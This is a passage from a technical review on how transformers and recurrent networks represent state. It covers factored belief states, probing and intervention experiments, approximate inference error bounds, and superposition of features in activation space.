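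The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighboring rearrangements in pairs, fours and so on, as in the general method of Liu and colleagues. Others computed the parity of the final order in the first few layers and used the combining method for everything else needed to identify that order. Li and colleagues describe the state in these models as two registers, one for the parity and one for the rest. They found no evidence that any model worked through the rearrangements one at a time.

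So gradient descent can separate out a state variable without being set up to do so, and here it is the same variable that is separated first in group theory. The other register took different forms in different training runs, and the models seemed to compute it by a fragile method that may have involved memorization. Which of the two methods a model learned depended largely on chance, although Li and colleagues could steer it with an intermediate training task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

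A transformer can also avoid the limit on depth by writing out intermediate steps and reading part of its state back from them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can track rearrangements of five objects using a number of written steps proportional to the input length.

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, carry a fixed-size vector from token to token and multiply it at each step by a matrix that depends on the token. If the matrix is diagonal, each number in the vector changes independently of the others. A layer is then a set of one-number machines running side by side, and a stack of layers is a cascade. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) use this structure in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* to work out what such models can compute.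 The answer depends partly on how the computer stores numbers. With floating-point numbers and no negative multipliers, these models cannot count modulo 2 or any other even number, but with unsigned integers they can.

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of matrices. Diagonal matrices with complex numbers can handle every solvable automaton, because multiplying by a complex number can rotate a value around a circle, but the number of layers may have to grow with the complexity of the automaton's groups. Terzić and colleagues' own design can simulate any automaton with N states in a single layer, including those that contain A5. However, their general construction uses one dimension for each state, so it loses the compactness of a factored description. A system with a million joint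 states would need a million dimensions.

Other designs can now track A5. The model in *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) does so with a fixed number of layers, using a nonlinear update that can still run in parallel. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that some state-space designs solve the task almost perfectly, which makes it less useful for comparing new designs. The task also leaves out much of what tracking state in ordinary text involves. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to track that a book ends up with Mary, then use that fact to predict a missing phrase about reading.

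## What independence between state variables means

The case for a factored description relies on the state variables being largely independent. "Independent" can mean at least five things, and a set of variables can be independent in some of these senses but not in others.

### Five kinds of independence

- Free combination: every combination of the variables' values can occur.
- Separate updating: no variable reads another, as in a product automaton.
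- Separate beliefs: for a reader who has seen the tokens so far, learning the value of one variable would reveal nothing further about the others.
- Separate storage: each variable has its own subspace of the network's activations.
- Separate effects: a change in one variable changes the output in the same way whatever the values of the others.

In the register machine with eight copies of its head, the copies update separately but don't combine freely, because they can never point to different places. The three-bit counter goes through all eight combinations of its bits, so they combine freely, but they don't update separately because the higher bits' updates depend on the lower bits. If the counter outputs its bits, they also have separate effects, because each bit controls its own part of the output. In the bridge-building game, the flip-flops for wood, iron, fire and steel update separately,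 but their effects are not separate, because iron makes no difference if the agent has steel, or if it lacks wood or fire.

Whether two variables are stored separately depends on the network as well as on the process it models. A network could store two independent bits x and y on perpendicular axes, or it could store the single number 2x + y, which determines both bits but puts them on one line. A network could also store two copies of the register's head on perpendicular axes even though the copies always agree, so perpendicular directions in the activations don't prove that two variables vary independently.

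Suppose a text says that exactly one of two brothers lied. Before reading that sentence, a reader may think that all four combinations of lying and not lying are possible, and that whether one brother lied is unrelated to whether the other did. Afterward, learning whether one brother lied tells the reader whether the other did. The reader's beliefs about the brothers are then no longer separate, even if neither brother influences the other.

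If the reader knows the value of every variable, its beliefs about them are trivially separate, because there is nothing left to learn. But a text predictor usually has to keep probabilities for variables the text has not yet determined, so how much it has to store depends on whether its beliefs about them are separate.

### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states, given the tokens so far and full knowledge of how the process works.

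*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. A predictor who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the process is about to emit a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 rules out the fixed 0, so the predictor knows that the second 1 was the random bit and that a 0 comes next.

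If the second token is a 0 instead, the process is equally likely to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 next. These next-token probabilities are the same as at the beginning, but the belief state and the predictions for later tokens are different. A belief state therefore holds more than the next-token probabilities.

To write the update as a formula, let η be the row of current probabilities. For each token x, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. This matrix is the token's transition operator. After the token x, the new belief state is

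η′ = ηT(x) / sum(ηT(x))

where "sum" adds up the entries of a row so that the new probabilities total 1. The new belief state depends only on the old one and the token, so belief states are themselves the states of a machine that reads tokens.

### When a product of beliefs stays a product

If the hidden state consists of two factors and beliefs about them are independent, the probability of each joint state is the probability of the first factor's value times the probability of the second's. The tensor product, written ⊗, lists all these products, so (a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd). A tensor product of two matrices applies each matrix to its own factor.

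Shai and colleagues call a process conditionally independent if every token's operator is a tensor product of one operator per factor, T(x) = T1(x) ⊗ T2(x). Two lines of algebra show that a product belief η1 ⊗ η2 then remains a product after every token:

(η1 ⊗ η2)(T1(x) ⊗ T2(x)) = η1T1(x) ⊗ η2T2(x)

η′ = [η1T1(x) / sum(η1T1(x))] ⊗ [η2T2(x) / sum(η2T2(x))]

The second line follows because the sum of a tensor product is the product of the sums. Each bracket is the ordinary update for one factor, so a predictor can update the two beliefs separately without writing out the joint one. The same holds for any number of factors.

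The saving is large. If factor n has d_n hidden states, the two kinds of belief need

joint dimension = (product of the d_n) − 1

factored dimension = sum of the (d_n − 1)

For five factors with three states each, the joint belief has 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. The factored belief, which keeps a separate distribution for each factor, has 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. We subtract 1 for each distribution because its probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others.

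### Two factors with two states each

The smallest example in the paper by Shai and colleagues has two factors of the same kind. Each has two states, which can be called low and high. A low factor always emits a 1 and then either stays low or moves to high. A high factor either emits a 0 and returns to low, or emits a 1 and stays high. The observer sees one token for each pair of emissions: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

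The paper does not specify the probabilities. If every choice is fifty-fifty, a 0 shows that the factor is now low, and after n 1s in a row following that 0, the probability that it is high is n/(n + 1). This probability never repeats as the run of 1s gets longer, so even a two-state factor can have infinitely many belief states. A finite automaton cannot have a separate state for each of them, but a single number is enough to describe any one.

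Let both factors start with probability 1/2 of being high, and let the tokens be B and then D. The first factor emits 0 and then 1, so its probability of being high goes to 0 and then to 1/2. The second factor emits 1 twice, and its probability goes to 2/3 and then to 3/4. The joint belief after D follows by multiplication:

| | Second factor low | Second factor high |
|---|---|---|
| First factor low | 1/8 | 3/8 |
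| First factor high | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The possible joint beliefs about the two factors fill a tetrahedron, with one corner for certainty about each joint state. The product beliefs form a curved two-dimensional surface inside it. Because this surface does not fit in any plane, a network that stored the joint probabilities would need three dimensions. The factored belief flattens the surface into a square, with one axis for each factor's probability, without losing information.

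### Factors that influence each other

An observer's beliefs about two factors can remain independent even when the update for one factor depends on the other. In a second version of the example, the second factor's transition probabilities depend on whether the first has just emitted a 0 or a 1. The token reveals which symbol the first factor emitted, so the observer knows which probabilities to use, and each token's operator is still a tensor product. Someone who did not see the tokens could find the two factors correlated, because both would reflect the same unseen emissions.

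Boyd and colleagues prove that the operators have this form for every loop-free network of machines whose outputs are all visible. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to loops, in which two agents respond to each other's visible actions. One agent will already have chosen an action that the observer has not yet seen, so that agent's state must include the pending action. If each agent has three hidden states and the pending action has three possible values, the joint belief has 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, and the factored belief has (3 − 1) + (9 − 1) = 10.

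Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of outputs can be described as two agents in a loop. A factored belief therefore helps only if its factors are small. Its existence alone is uninformative, just as we learn nothing about an automaton from the fact that its states can be numbered in binary.

These results hold only if the influence passes through outputs that the observer sees. In one example from Ehrlich and colleagues, the exact belief has 8 dimensions when both agents' outputs are visible and about 22 when one agent's are hidden, so a predictor has more to track when information is removed from the token stream. Boyd and colleagues describe a Mars rover whose battery works less well in the cold and whose heater needs the battery. Knowing the hidden state of either part improves predictions about the other, so their method keeps battery and temperature in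 one module.

### How tokens correlate beliefs

Factors that never influence each other can also become correlated in a predictor's beliefs. The standard model of this case is the factorial hidden Markov model, which splits the hidden state into several variables (Ghahramani and Jordan, *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, 1997). The probability of a joint transition is the product of one transition probability per variable (*Exploiting locality in high-dimensional factorial hidden Markov models*, 2019), but an observation may depend on several variables at once, as the sentence about the two brothers does. *Classification of Human Whole-Body Motion using Hidden Markov Models* (2016) notes that the variables are independent beforehand but become dependent given the observations, which makes exact calculation infeasible.

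Shai and colleagues produce the same effect with noise. They send each token through a channel that, with probability ε, replaces it with a random one. The factors evolve exactly as before, but the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine. With the four tokens of the small example, the operator becomes

T(x) = (1 − ε) T1(x) ⊗ T2(x) + (ε/4) T1 ⊗ T2

where T1 and T2 describe how the factors move when their emissions are unknown. Each term is a tensor product, but their sum generally is not.

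Suppose ε is 0.2, both factors have probability 1/2 of being high, and the observer sees an A. Each factor emits a 0 with probability 1/4, so a genuine A has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. A random A from the noise has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05, so the A is equally likely to be genuine or random. Both factors are now low if it is genuine, and all four joint states are equally likely if it is random. Averaging the two cases gives probability 5/8 that both are low and 1/8 for each of the other three joint states.

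Taken alone, each factor is low with probability 3/4. If the observer learned that the second factor is high, they would know the A was random, and the probability that the first is low would fall to 1/2. If they learned instead that the second is low, that probability would rise to 5/6. The factors are correlated in the observer's beliefs because both depend on whether the A was genuine.

### What a factored belief loses

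A predictor that keeps only the separate probabilities would reconstruct the joint belief by multiplying them. It would get 9/16 for both factors low, 3/16 for each mixed state and 1/16 for both high. The correct values are 5/8 for both low and 1/8 for each of the other three states.

Total correlation measures this difference. For a joint belief η with separate beliefs η1, ..., ηN, it is

C = sum over joint states s of η(s) × log2[η(s) / (η1(s1) × ... × ηN(sN))]

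This is the relative entropy between the joint belief and the product, a standard measure of the information lost by using one distribution when another is correct. It is zero exactly when the joint belief is a product. It is one bit for the two brothers, if each was equally likely to be the liar, and about 0.074 bits in the noisy example. Shai and colleagues point out that no other product is closer to the joint belief by this measure, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives the best factored approximation.

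Total correlation is also an upper limit on the expected loss in predicting all future tokens from that moment. The loss on the next token can be much smaller. In the noisy example, the probability of another A is 7.5% under the exact belief and 6.25% under the factored one. The expected loss on the next token, taken over all four possible tokens, is less than 0.004 bits.

A language model could therefore represent beliefs separately as an approximation, which would lose a little accuracy but use far fewer dimensions. Small transformers trained on the noisy process do start with a nearly factored representation.

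### Whether the errors build up

A predictor that discards correlations at every step might drift further and further from the correct belief. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) studies when this happens in systems whose variables have local update rules but partly hidden values. Local update rules do not guarantee that beliefs about the variables stay independent. In the paper's example, each variable has only a few connections, but all the variables become correlated within three time steps, or two if there is an observation.

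Their method updates the approximate belief with the full model, takes the separate probabilities for each group of variables, and multiplies them to get the next approximate belief. Each such step adds some error, at most ε in relative entropy (ε here has nothing to do with the noise level above). But random transitions also make the system forget its past, which brings the exact and approximate beliefs closer together. Boyen and Koller prove that each transition shrinks their relative entropy by a factor of at least 1 − γ. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states. Old errors fade while new ones arrive, and the expected total stays below

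ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + ... = ε/γ

For a bit that flips with probability 0.01 at each step, the mixing rate γ is 0.02, so the expected error never exceeds 50 times the error of one step. For twenty such bits treated as one system, γ is at most about 10^−14, which makes the bound useless. Boyen and Koller show that if the bits evolve independently and the approximate belief is a product of separate beliefs about each bit, the rate is again 0.02, even if the exact belief contains many correlations between bits.

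Interaction between parts of the state weakens the guarantee. If each part depends on at most r others and influences at most q others, the proven rate is (γ/r)^q. A variable that influences many others therefore especially weakens the guarantee, because its influence is unlikely to disappear everywhere at once.

The bound also fails when γ is 0, which happens if two states can never lead to the same next state. This is true of every counter and of any bit that keeps its value forever. If a story names the murderer's accomplice on page one and that fact never changes, the transitions will not correct a mistake about it. Later observations may correct the mistake, and in Boyen and Koller's experiments observations usually lowered the average error, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

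In practice, the method did far better than the bound. On a model of freeway traffic with ten variables, the grouping determined the accuracy:

| Grouping of the ten variables | Average error (relative entropy) |
|---|---|
| Two weakly interacting groups of five | 0.0006 |
| The same groups split further, into 3, 2, 4 and 1 | 0.015 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 4 that ignore the model's structure | 0.13 |

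Splitting the variables into two groups of five made the calculation 15 times faster than the exact one. The provable rate at which errors shrink was only 4 × 10^−8, which would allow an error 25 million times that of a single step. On a model of a water purification plant, letting the groups overlap reduced the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015. A good factored description may therefore need to keep some variables together or put some in more than one group.

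A small relative entropy does not guarantee good decisions either. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, a paper on agents that act on uncertain beliefs, criticizes Boyen and Koller for choosing their groups to minimize relative entropy rather than the loss in expected value. If an action is disastrous only when two unlikely conditions hold together, a factored belief can be accurate as measured by relative entropy and still badly underestimate the danger.

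## Transformers trained on data with known parts

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data whose parts were known exactly, to find out whether the networks store their beliefs about those parts jointly or separately. Their prediction, the Factored World Hypothesis, is that when the factors of a process are conditionally independent given the tokens, a trained network keeps its belief about each factor in a separate subspace, at right angles to the others. Beliefs about the five factors in their main experiment would then take 10 dimensions, while a joint belief would take 242.

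### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Three of the five factors were copies of Mess3, a process with three hidden states. At each step, Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits one of three symbols, which matches the new state with probability 0.6. The other two factors were copies of the Bloch walk, which emits one of four symbols. No finite set of hidden states can generate the Bloch walk, but a single quantum bit can. A belief about Mess3 is a point in a triangle and a belief about the Bloch walk is a point in a disc, so each factor needs two dimensions.

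At each step, Shai and colleagues merged the five symbols into one whole number from 0 to 431, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 became token 200. A marker for the start of each sequence brought the vocabulary to 433 tokens. A four-layer transformer received only these numbers and learned to predict the next one. Nothing in its input showed that tokens 199 and 200 share four of their five symbols.

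Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions in use with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Before training, about 100 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the final layer's residual stream. Early in training the number fell below 10, and it then settled at about 11. A joint belief would vary unevenly across its 242 dimensions, so they expected 136 directions to cover 95% of its variance. The 11 observed should therefore be compared with 136 rather than 242, and the difference still clearly favors the factored form.

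The network still factored its beliefs when the residual stream had 480 dimensions, about twice as many as the joint belief needs, which suggests that lack of room is not the only reason for the factoring.

A low count does not prove that each factor has its own directions, so Shai and colleagues also ran a "vary-one" test. They generated sequences in which one factor's symbols changed while those of the other four stayed fixed. For each fixed setting, they subtracted the average activation to remove the other four factors' contribution. The remaining variation showed which directions encoded the changing factor. If the five subspaces are perpendicular, their separate dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the vary-one data together. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined dimension. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined dimension was 12, so the subspaces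 were nearly perpendicular but still overlapped a little.

They also measured the overlap between pairs of subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (one contains the other). The overlap fell sharply in all ten pairs for the two main directions of each factor, which carried most of the belief. The weaker directions that also changed with a factor did not separate in the same way.

The separation starts in the token embedding, the table that gives each token its vector before any layer acts on it. After training, this table varied along about 12 directions, the number needed to keep the symbols of the five processes apart. Three of the processes have three symbols each, which differ along two dimensions, and the other two have four symbols each, which differ along three, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The model learned from prediction alone which tokens share a symbol.

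The data also made the factors easy to separate, because every token was an exact combination of one symbol from each process. A fixed table could therefore sort the evidence for all five factors before the model used any context. Words do not divide up this way. For example, what "bank" indicates about a text's topic depends on the words around it, so a language model has to do much of the sorting in its later layers.

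### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain, and the symbol from each process changed the probabilities of the next. The tokens reveal all the symbols, so an ideal observer's beliefs about the processes stay separate. The transformer again settled at about 10 dimensions, and a linear probe could read off the belief about each process. The vary-one test does not work for a chain, because changing one process also changes those after it. The evidence for perpendicular subspaces is weaker without that test, since a probe can read two beliefs accurately even if their subspaces overlap.

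To test what happens when a factored belief loses information, Shai and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones at rates from 0.1% to 50%. At every noise level, the model's representation first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed close to that form. With more noise, it slowly spread into further dimensions, and the model's predictions improved. Even at 50%, the final representation looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

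Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning that they tend to learn factored solutions even when others fit the data better. The low-noise runs are weak evidence for this, because a factored belief loses very little there. The high-noise runs are stronger evidence, but they also have a simpler possible explanation. The separate beliefs may provide most of the possible improvement in prediction, so gradient descent would learn them first and the correlations later. Under either explanation, a factored description can fit a model well early in training and less well once the model predicts better.

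Recurrent networks gave a similar but less clear result. A plain recurrent network with 32 units needed 10 directions for 95% of the variance, but it was too small to hold the joint belief. With 64 units, it needed about 16. A network with 256 units is more informative because it could have held the joint belief, yet it still came much closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control their memory, used extra directions even at 32 units.

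### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich and colleagues asked whether transformers also factor their beliefs about two agents in a loop. Their theorem that any process with two streams of outputs can be described this way has a short proof. Let x and y be the two outputs at one step. By the rules of probability,

P(x, y | past) = P(y | past) × P(x | y, past)

The first term on the right can serve as one agent's rule for choosing y, and the second as the other agent's rule for choosing x after seeing y. Multiplying these terms over all the steps recovers the whole process. But "past" means the full history of both streams, so each agent may have to remember all of it. For example, we could split any book into its odd- and even-numbered words and describe it as a conversation between two agents, but each agent would be about as complicated as the book. The experiments therefore have to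 show that a network finds a factoring with small parts and uses it.

In the main experiment, one agent was a version of Mess3 and the other had two hidden states. After training, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992, meaning they captured at least 99.2% of the variation in the true beliefs.

To test whether the model used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one of them. They fitted a linear map from the two beliefs to the final layer's activations. They then used the map to edit the activation, swapping in a belief about one agent from a different sequence, and compared the model's output with the ideal prediction for the new pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the ideal prediction. Partial edits produced the corresponding intermediate predictions, which suggests that the model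 had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than just memorizing the cases it had seen.

It mattered greatly whether the map was fitted from activations to beliefs or from beliefs to activations. A probe maps activations to beliefs, and the directions it reads from sometimes seemed to mirror a belief but had little effect on the output. Someone who edited a model along those directions could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the belief.

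The edits worked poorly when one of the agents was a low/high process like the one in the earlier two-factor example. In one arrangement, they closed 74% and 90% of the gap for the two agents. In the other, they closed 69% of the gap for one agent but moved the output further from the target for the other. Ehrlich and colleagues could not explain this. The agents' subspaces overlapped substantially in all their setups, including those where the edits worked, so the overlap does not account for the failures. Beliefs can therefore have nearly separate effects without being stored in perpendicular subspaces.

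These edits came after the last layer, just before the model computed its output. They therefore tested how the model turns its beliefs into a prediction, but not whether it updates each belief separately from one token to the next, as a local update rule requires.

### More agents and hidden actions

Factoring should save more dimensions as the number of agents grows. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with a version of the game "telephone" in which N agents form a ring and each passes a symbol to the next. Each agent has three hidden states and three possible pending actions, so the factored belief has at most 8N dimensions, while the joint belief has up to 9^N − 1. For five agents, these limits are 40 and 59,048.

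With three, four and five agents, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance in the residual stream was within one of the number for the ideal factored beliefs. The ideal joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions, 2.5 to 11 times as many. The numbers for the joint beliefs are far below 9^N − 1 because most of the variance lies along a few directions.

That is also a weakness of counting dimensions by variance. A feature that changes the activations only slightly may fall within the remaining 5%, even if the model relies on it. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that the method also cannot count features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The counts therefore show how compact the main part of the representation is, but they don't cover everything the network stores.

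Another experiment tested the prediction that hiding one agent's actions makes a predictor's task more complex. Ehrlich and colleagues built five random versions of a loop between two agents with five states each. For each version, they trained one transformer on both agents' actions and two others on only one agent's actions. The models trained on both agents needed an average of 16 directions to account for 95% of the variance, while those trained on one agent needed 27 or 28. The single-agent models needed more directions in all ten comparisons within a version, but the difference was not consistent at an 80% threshold.

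The ideal belief needs only 8 directions when both agents are visible, half as many as the models used. The activations therefore contain much besides the belief, and the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The result still matters for language models, because text usually leaves out much of what people know and do.

### A test of the single automaton

A trained transformer might still be well described by one short list of states if the process behind its data has only a few. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states and six tokens. Its three versions had the same transitions between hidden states but different token probabilities. In the easy version, three of the four states had a typical token with a probability above 0.7. In the hard version, no token had a probability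 above 0.25 in any state, so the tokens revealed little about the hidden state. All the models predicted almost as well as an ideal predictor.

The method sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the model moved from one cluster to another. These counts give a table of transition probabilities. Relative entropy measures how far this table is from the true one, with zero meaning a perfect match.

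| Source of the transition table | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer with shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the clusters recovered the transitions fairly well, but clusters from an untrained network did almost as well. Even an untrained network mixes recent tokens into its activations, and in this version a single token carries a lot of information about the hidden state. Training clearly helped only in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters did no better than shuffled labels.

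Interventions followed the same pattern. In the easy and medium versions, replacing an activation with the center of the cluster for a given state moved the output toward the predictions for that state, while using the center of a wrong cluster did not. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters had practically the same effect.

The list of states fails in the hard version, even though the data came from a machine with four states and the models predicted it well. An ideal observer who guessed the most likely hidden state would be right only 38% of the time in that version and 56% in the easy one. A good predictor therefore has to use degrees of belief about the hidden state, which vary smoothly and need not form four clusters.

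The method was also given the correct number of states and labeled examples for matching the clusters, which would not be available for a real language model. Rewriting the activations with a sparse autoencoder first did not improve the results.

This experiment is evidence against dividing activations into a few discrete states. A factored description could also fail for this reason if it gave each variable only a few possible values. The factors in the experiments of Shai and Ehrlich and their colleagues avoid the problem because each is a small continuous space of beliefs. The experiment does not directly compare a single automaton with a factored description, because its process had no separate parts.

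### What untrained networks already contain

An untrained network is an important control for belief probes too. In Abdullah X's experiment, a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs from trained networks with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but it did not do reliably better on them than on untrained networks. A probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better. In one of the loops that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before any training. Training then raised it to at least 0.998, so only a small part of the final R² came from training.

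This weakens any argument that rests only on a successful probe, especially when the sequences are short and recent tokens largely determine the belief. The objection applies less to the dimension counts of Shai and colleagues. Their untrained networks spread activations over about 100 dimensions and had heavily overlapping subspaces, so training produced the compact, separated form.

### Longer training and more natural text

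Even on a simple process, a network's representation may only approximate the ideal beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained transformers with about 142,000 parameters on a single Mess3 process. Over 10 million training steps, a belief probe's error fell smoothly along with the prediction error. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error rose again and then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the ideal representation while approaching a slightly different one.

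All these processes are also far simpler than language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real text by adding one hidden variable to documents written by a language model. As the model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the choice usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbor. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents and probed it for the ideal belief about the current direction.

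The probe reached an R² of 0.49, far below the values above 0.99 on purely artificial data. A control model reached 0.41 on the same documents, although its training text let the variable jump from any of the same eight directions to any other. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the current direction in recent text, and only about 0.08 came from having learned how the variable moves. The experiment planted only one variable, so it doesn't show whether a model would represent several such variables separately.

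Evidence from large pretrained models is only beginning to appear. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for belief states in models given sequences from a hidden Markov model in their context window. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches pretrained models for beliefs about ordinary text, and finds only one group of features for which both prediction and intervention support interpreting the features as beliefs.

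## Superposition: how many state variables fit in one vector

In the main experiment of Shai and colleagues, the residual stream had 120 dimensions, more than enough for every factor to have its own perpendicular subspace. A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions, but the model may have to track far more features than that. It can do so only through superposition, in which features share dimensions.

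### Composition against superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the idea with examples from the neuroscientist Thorpe. Suppose a few neurons, each either on or off, have to represent a colored shape. With four colors and four shapes, there are 16 combinations, and at least three codes are possible:

- One neuron per combination takes 16 neurons, with one on at a time. This is a list of joint states, like a single automaton.
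- One neuron per color and one per shape takes 8 neurons, with two on at a time. This is a product of a color variable and a shape variable.
- A dense code gives each combination its own pattern of on and off across 4 neurons. This is a binary numbering of the joint states.

The codes differ in what a later neuron can pick out using a weighted sum and a threshold. With one neuron per combination, the later neuron can respond to any set of combinations, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. With separate color and shape neurons, it can respond to everything green but not to that mixed set. The weights for "black" plus "circle" and for "white" plus "triangle" would both have to exceed the threshold while "black" plus "triangle" and "white" plus "circle" stayed below it, which is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total. With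 the dense code, a later neuron usually can't pick out even a single color.

Olah calls using separate neurons for color and shape "composition" and calls the dense code "maximal superposition", and argues that the two compete for the same resource. A set of m on/off neurons has 2^m settings. Representing n features in every combination takes 2^n settings, so m neurons can hold at most m such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can hold 2^m items, although reading them back takes a nonlinear step. Ten neurons can therefore hold up to ten freely combining features or 1,024 mutually exclusive items.

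Another of Thorpe's codes mixes the two strategies. Neurons A and B together mean "green", and neurons D and E together mean "square". The colors can share neurons because an object has only one color, but any color can still combine with any shape. In terms of state variables, mutually exclusive features are values of a single variable. There is then a tradeoff between the number of variables and the number of values each can have.

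### How sparsity makes room

Features can share dimensions without excluding each other completely, as long as few are active at once. For example, 1,000 on/off features have 2^1000 joint states if they combine freely. If exactly 10 are on at a time, they have about 2.6 × 10^23 joint states, which can be numbered with 78 bits.

Five 16-bit numbers could hold those 78 bits, but only as a dense code that later layers could hardly use. The number of dimensions a model needs therefore depends on how it reads the features back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements. On the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions are enough to store n features of which at most k are active. In the example, that is a constant times about 46, using natural logarithms.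 The features are recovered by searching, among all the sets of values that could have produced the vector, for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

A neuron in the next layer only takes one weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues prove that if a weighted sum must recover every feature accurately for every allowed combination, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k², rather than k, where k is the number of features active at once. Adding a threshold does not help much. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but allowing many to be active at once requires many more dimensions.

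### A thin slice of a product

The second premise of the argument for factoring was that a model's distinctions vary along separate variables. This can still hold for a state in superposition, because its features can be close to statistically independent even though almost none of their 2^1000 combinations ever occur.

Suppose exactly 10 of 1,000 features are active at a time, and all sets of 10 are equally likely. Each feature is then on with probability 1%, and learning that one is on lowers the probability of any other only to 0.9%. Describing the features separately takes about 81 bits and describing them jointly takes about 78, so the total correlation is about 3 bits. The allowed states are a small fraction of all on/off combinations mainly because each feature is rare, since the features hardly constrain one another.

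The same sparsity could have a different cause. Suppose the 1,000 features form 10 groups of 100, and exactly one feature in each group is on. Each group is then a variable with 100 values, and every combination of values is possible, which gives 100^10 = 10^20 joint states. An analyst who treated each feature as a variable would find strong dependence, because each active feature rules out the 99 others in its group. The premise still holds if the groups are treated as the variables instead of the individual features.

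Sparsity alone does not guarantee either structure. A process could allow 10^20 arbitrary sets of ten features that can only be described by listing them all. Counting the active features therefore isn't enough to determine whether the state can be factored.

### Interference

When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up traces of others. Let feature j have value f_j and direction w_j. The stored vector is h = f_1w_1 + ... + f_nw_n. A reader for feature i takes the inner product of h with a reading direction v_i, scaled so that v_i · w_i = 1, and gets

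v_i · h = f_i + sum over j ≠ i of (v_i · w_j) f_j

The sum on the right is the interference, which depends on the overlap between the reading direction for i and the stored directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's stored direction, so both readings are exact. Every feature can be read exactly in this way only when there are no more features than dimensions.

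With random directions in d dimensions and k active features, interference on a single reading is typically about √(k/d), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, note. For 10 active features and a threshold halfway between off and on, a normal approximation gives these numbers of inactive features that a reader would wrongly count as on:

| Dimensions | False alarms with 1,000 features | False alarms with 1,000,000 features |
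|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 13,000 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

A vector with 1,000 dimensions can hold a million features with about one false alarm in every three vectors. Guaranteeing a correct reading for every combination of features takes many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues do this by keeping the overlap between any two directions small. For ten overlaps to always add up to an error below one half, each must be below 0.05. With random directions, this takes roughly 10,000 dimensions for 1,000 features, which is more than one per feature, but only roughly 20,000 for a million features, which is far fewer than one per feature.

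Interference also affects the local update rules. A rule that should depend on two variables receives small contributions from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its reading directions, so strictly speaking it depends on almost the whole state. The rule stays local only if a threshold or another nonlinearity removes these contributions before they affect the result. Editing one feature also slightly changes the readings of others.

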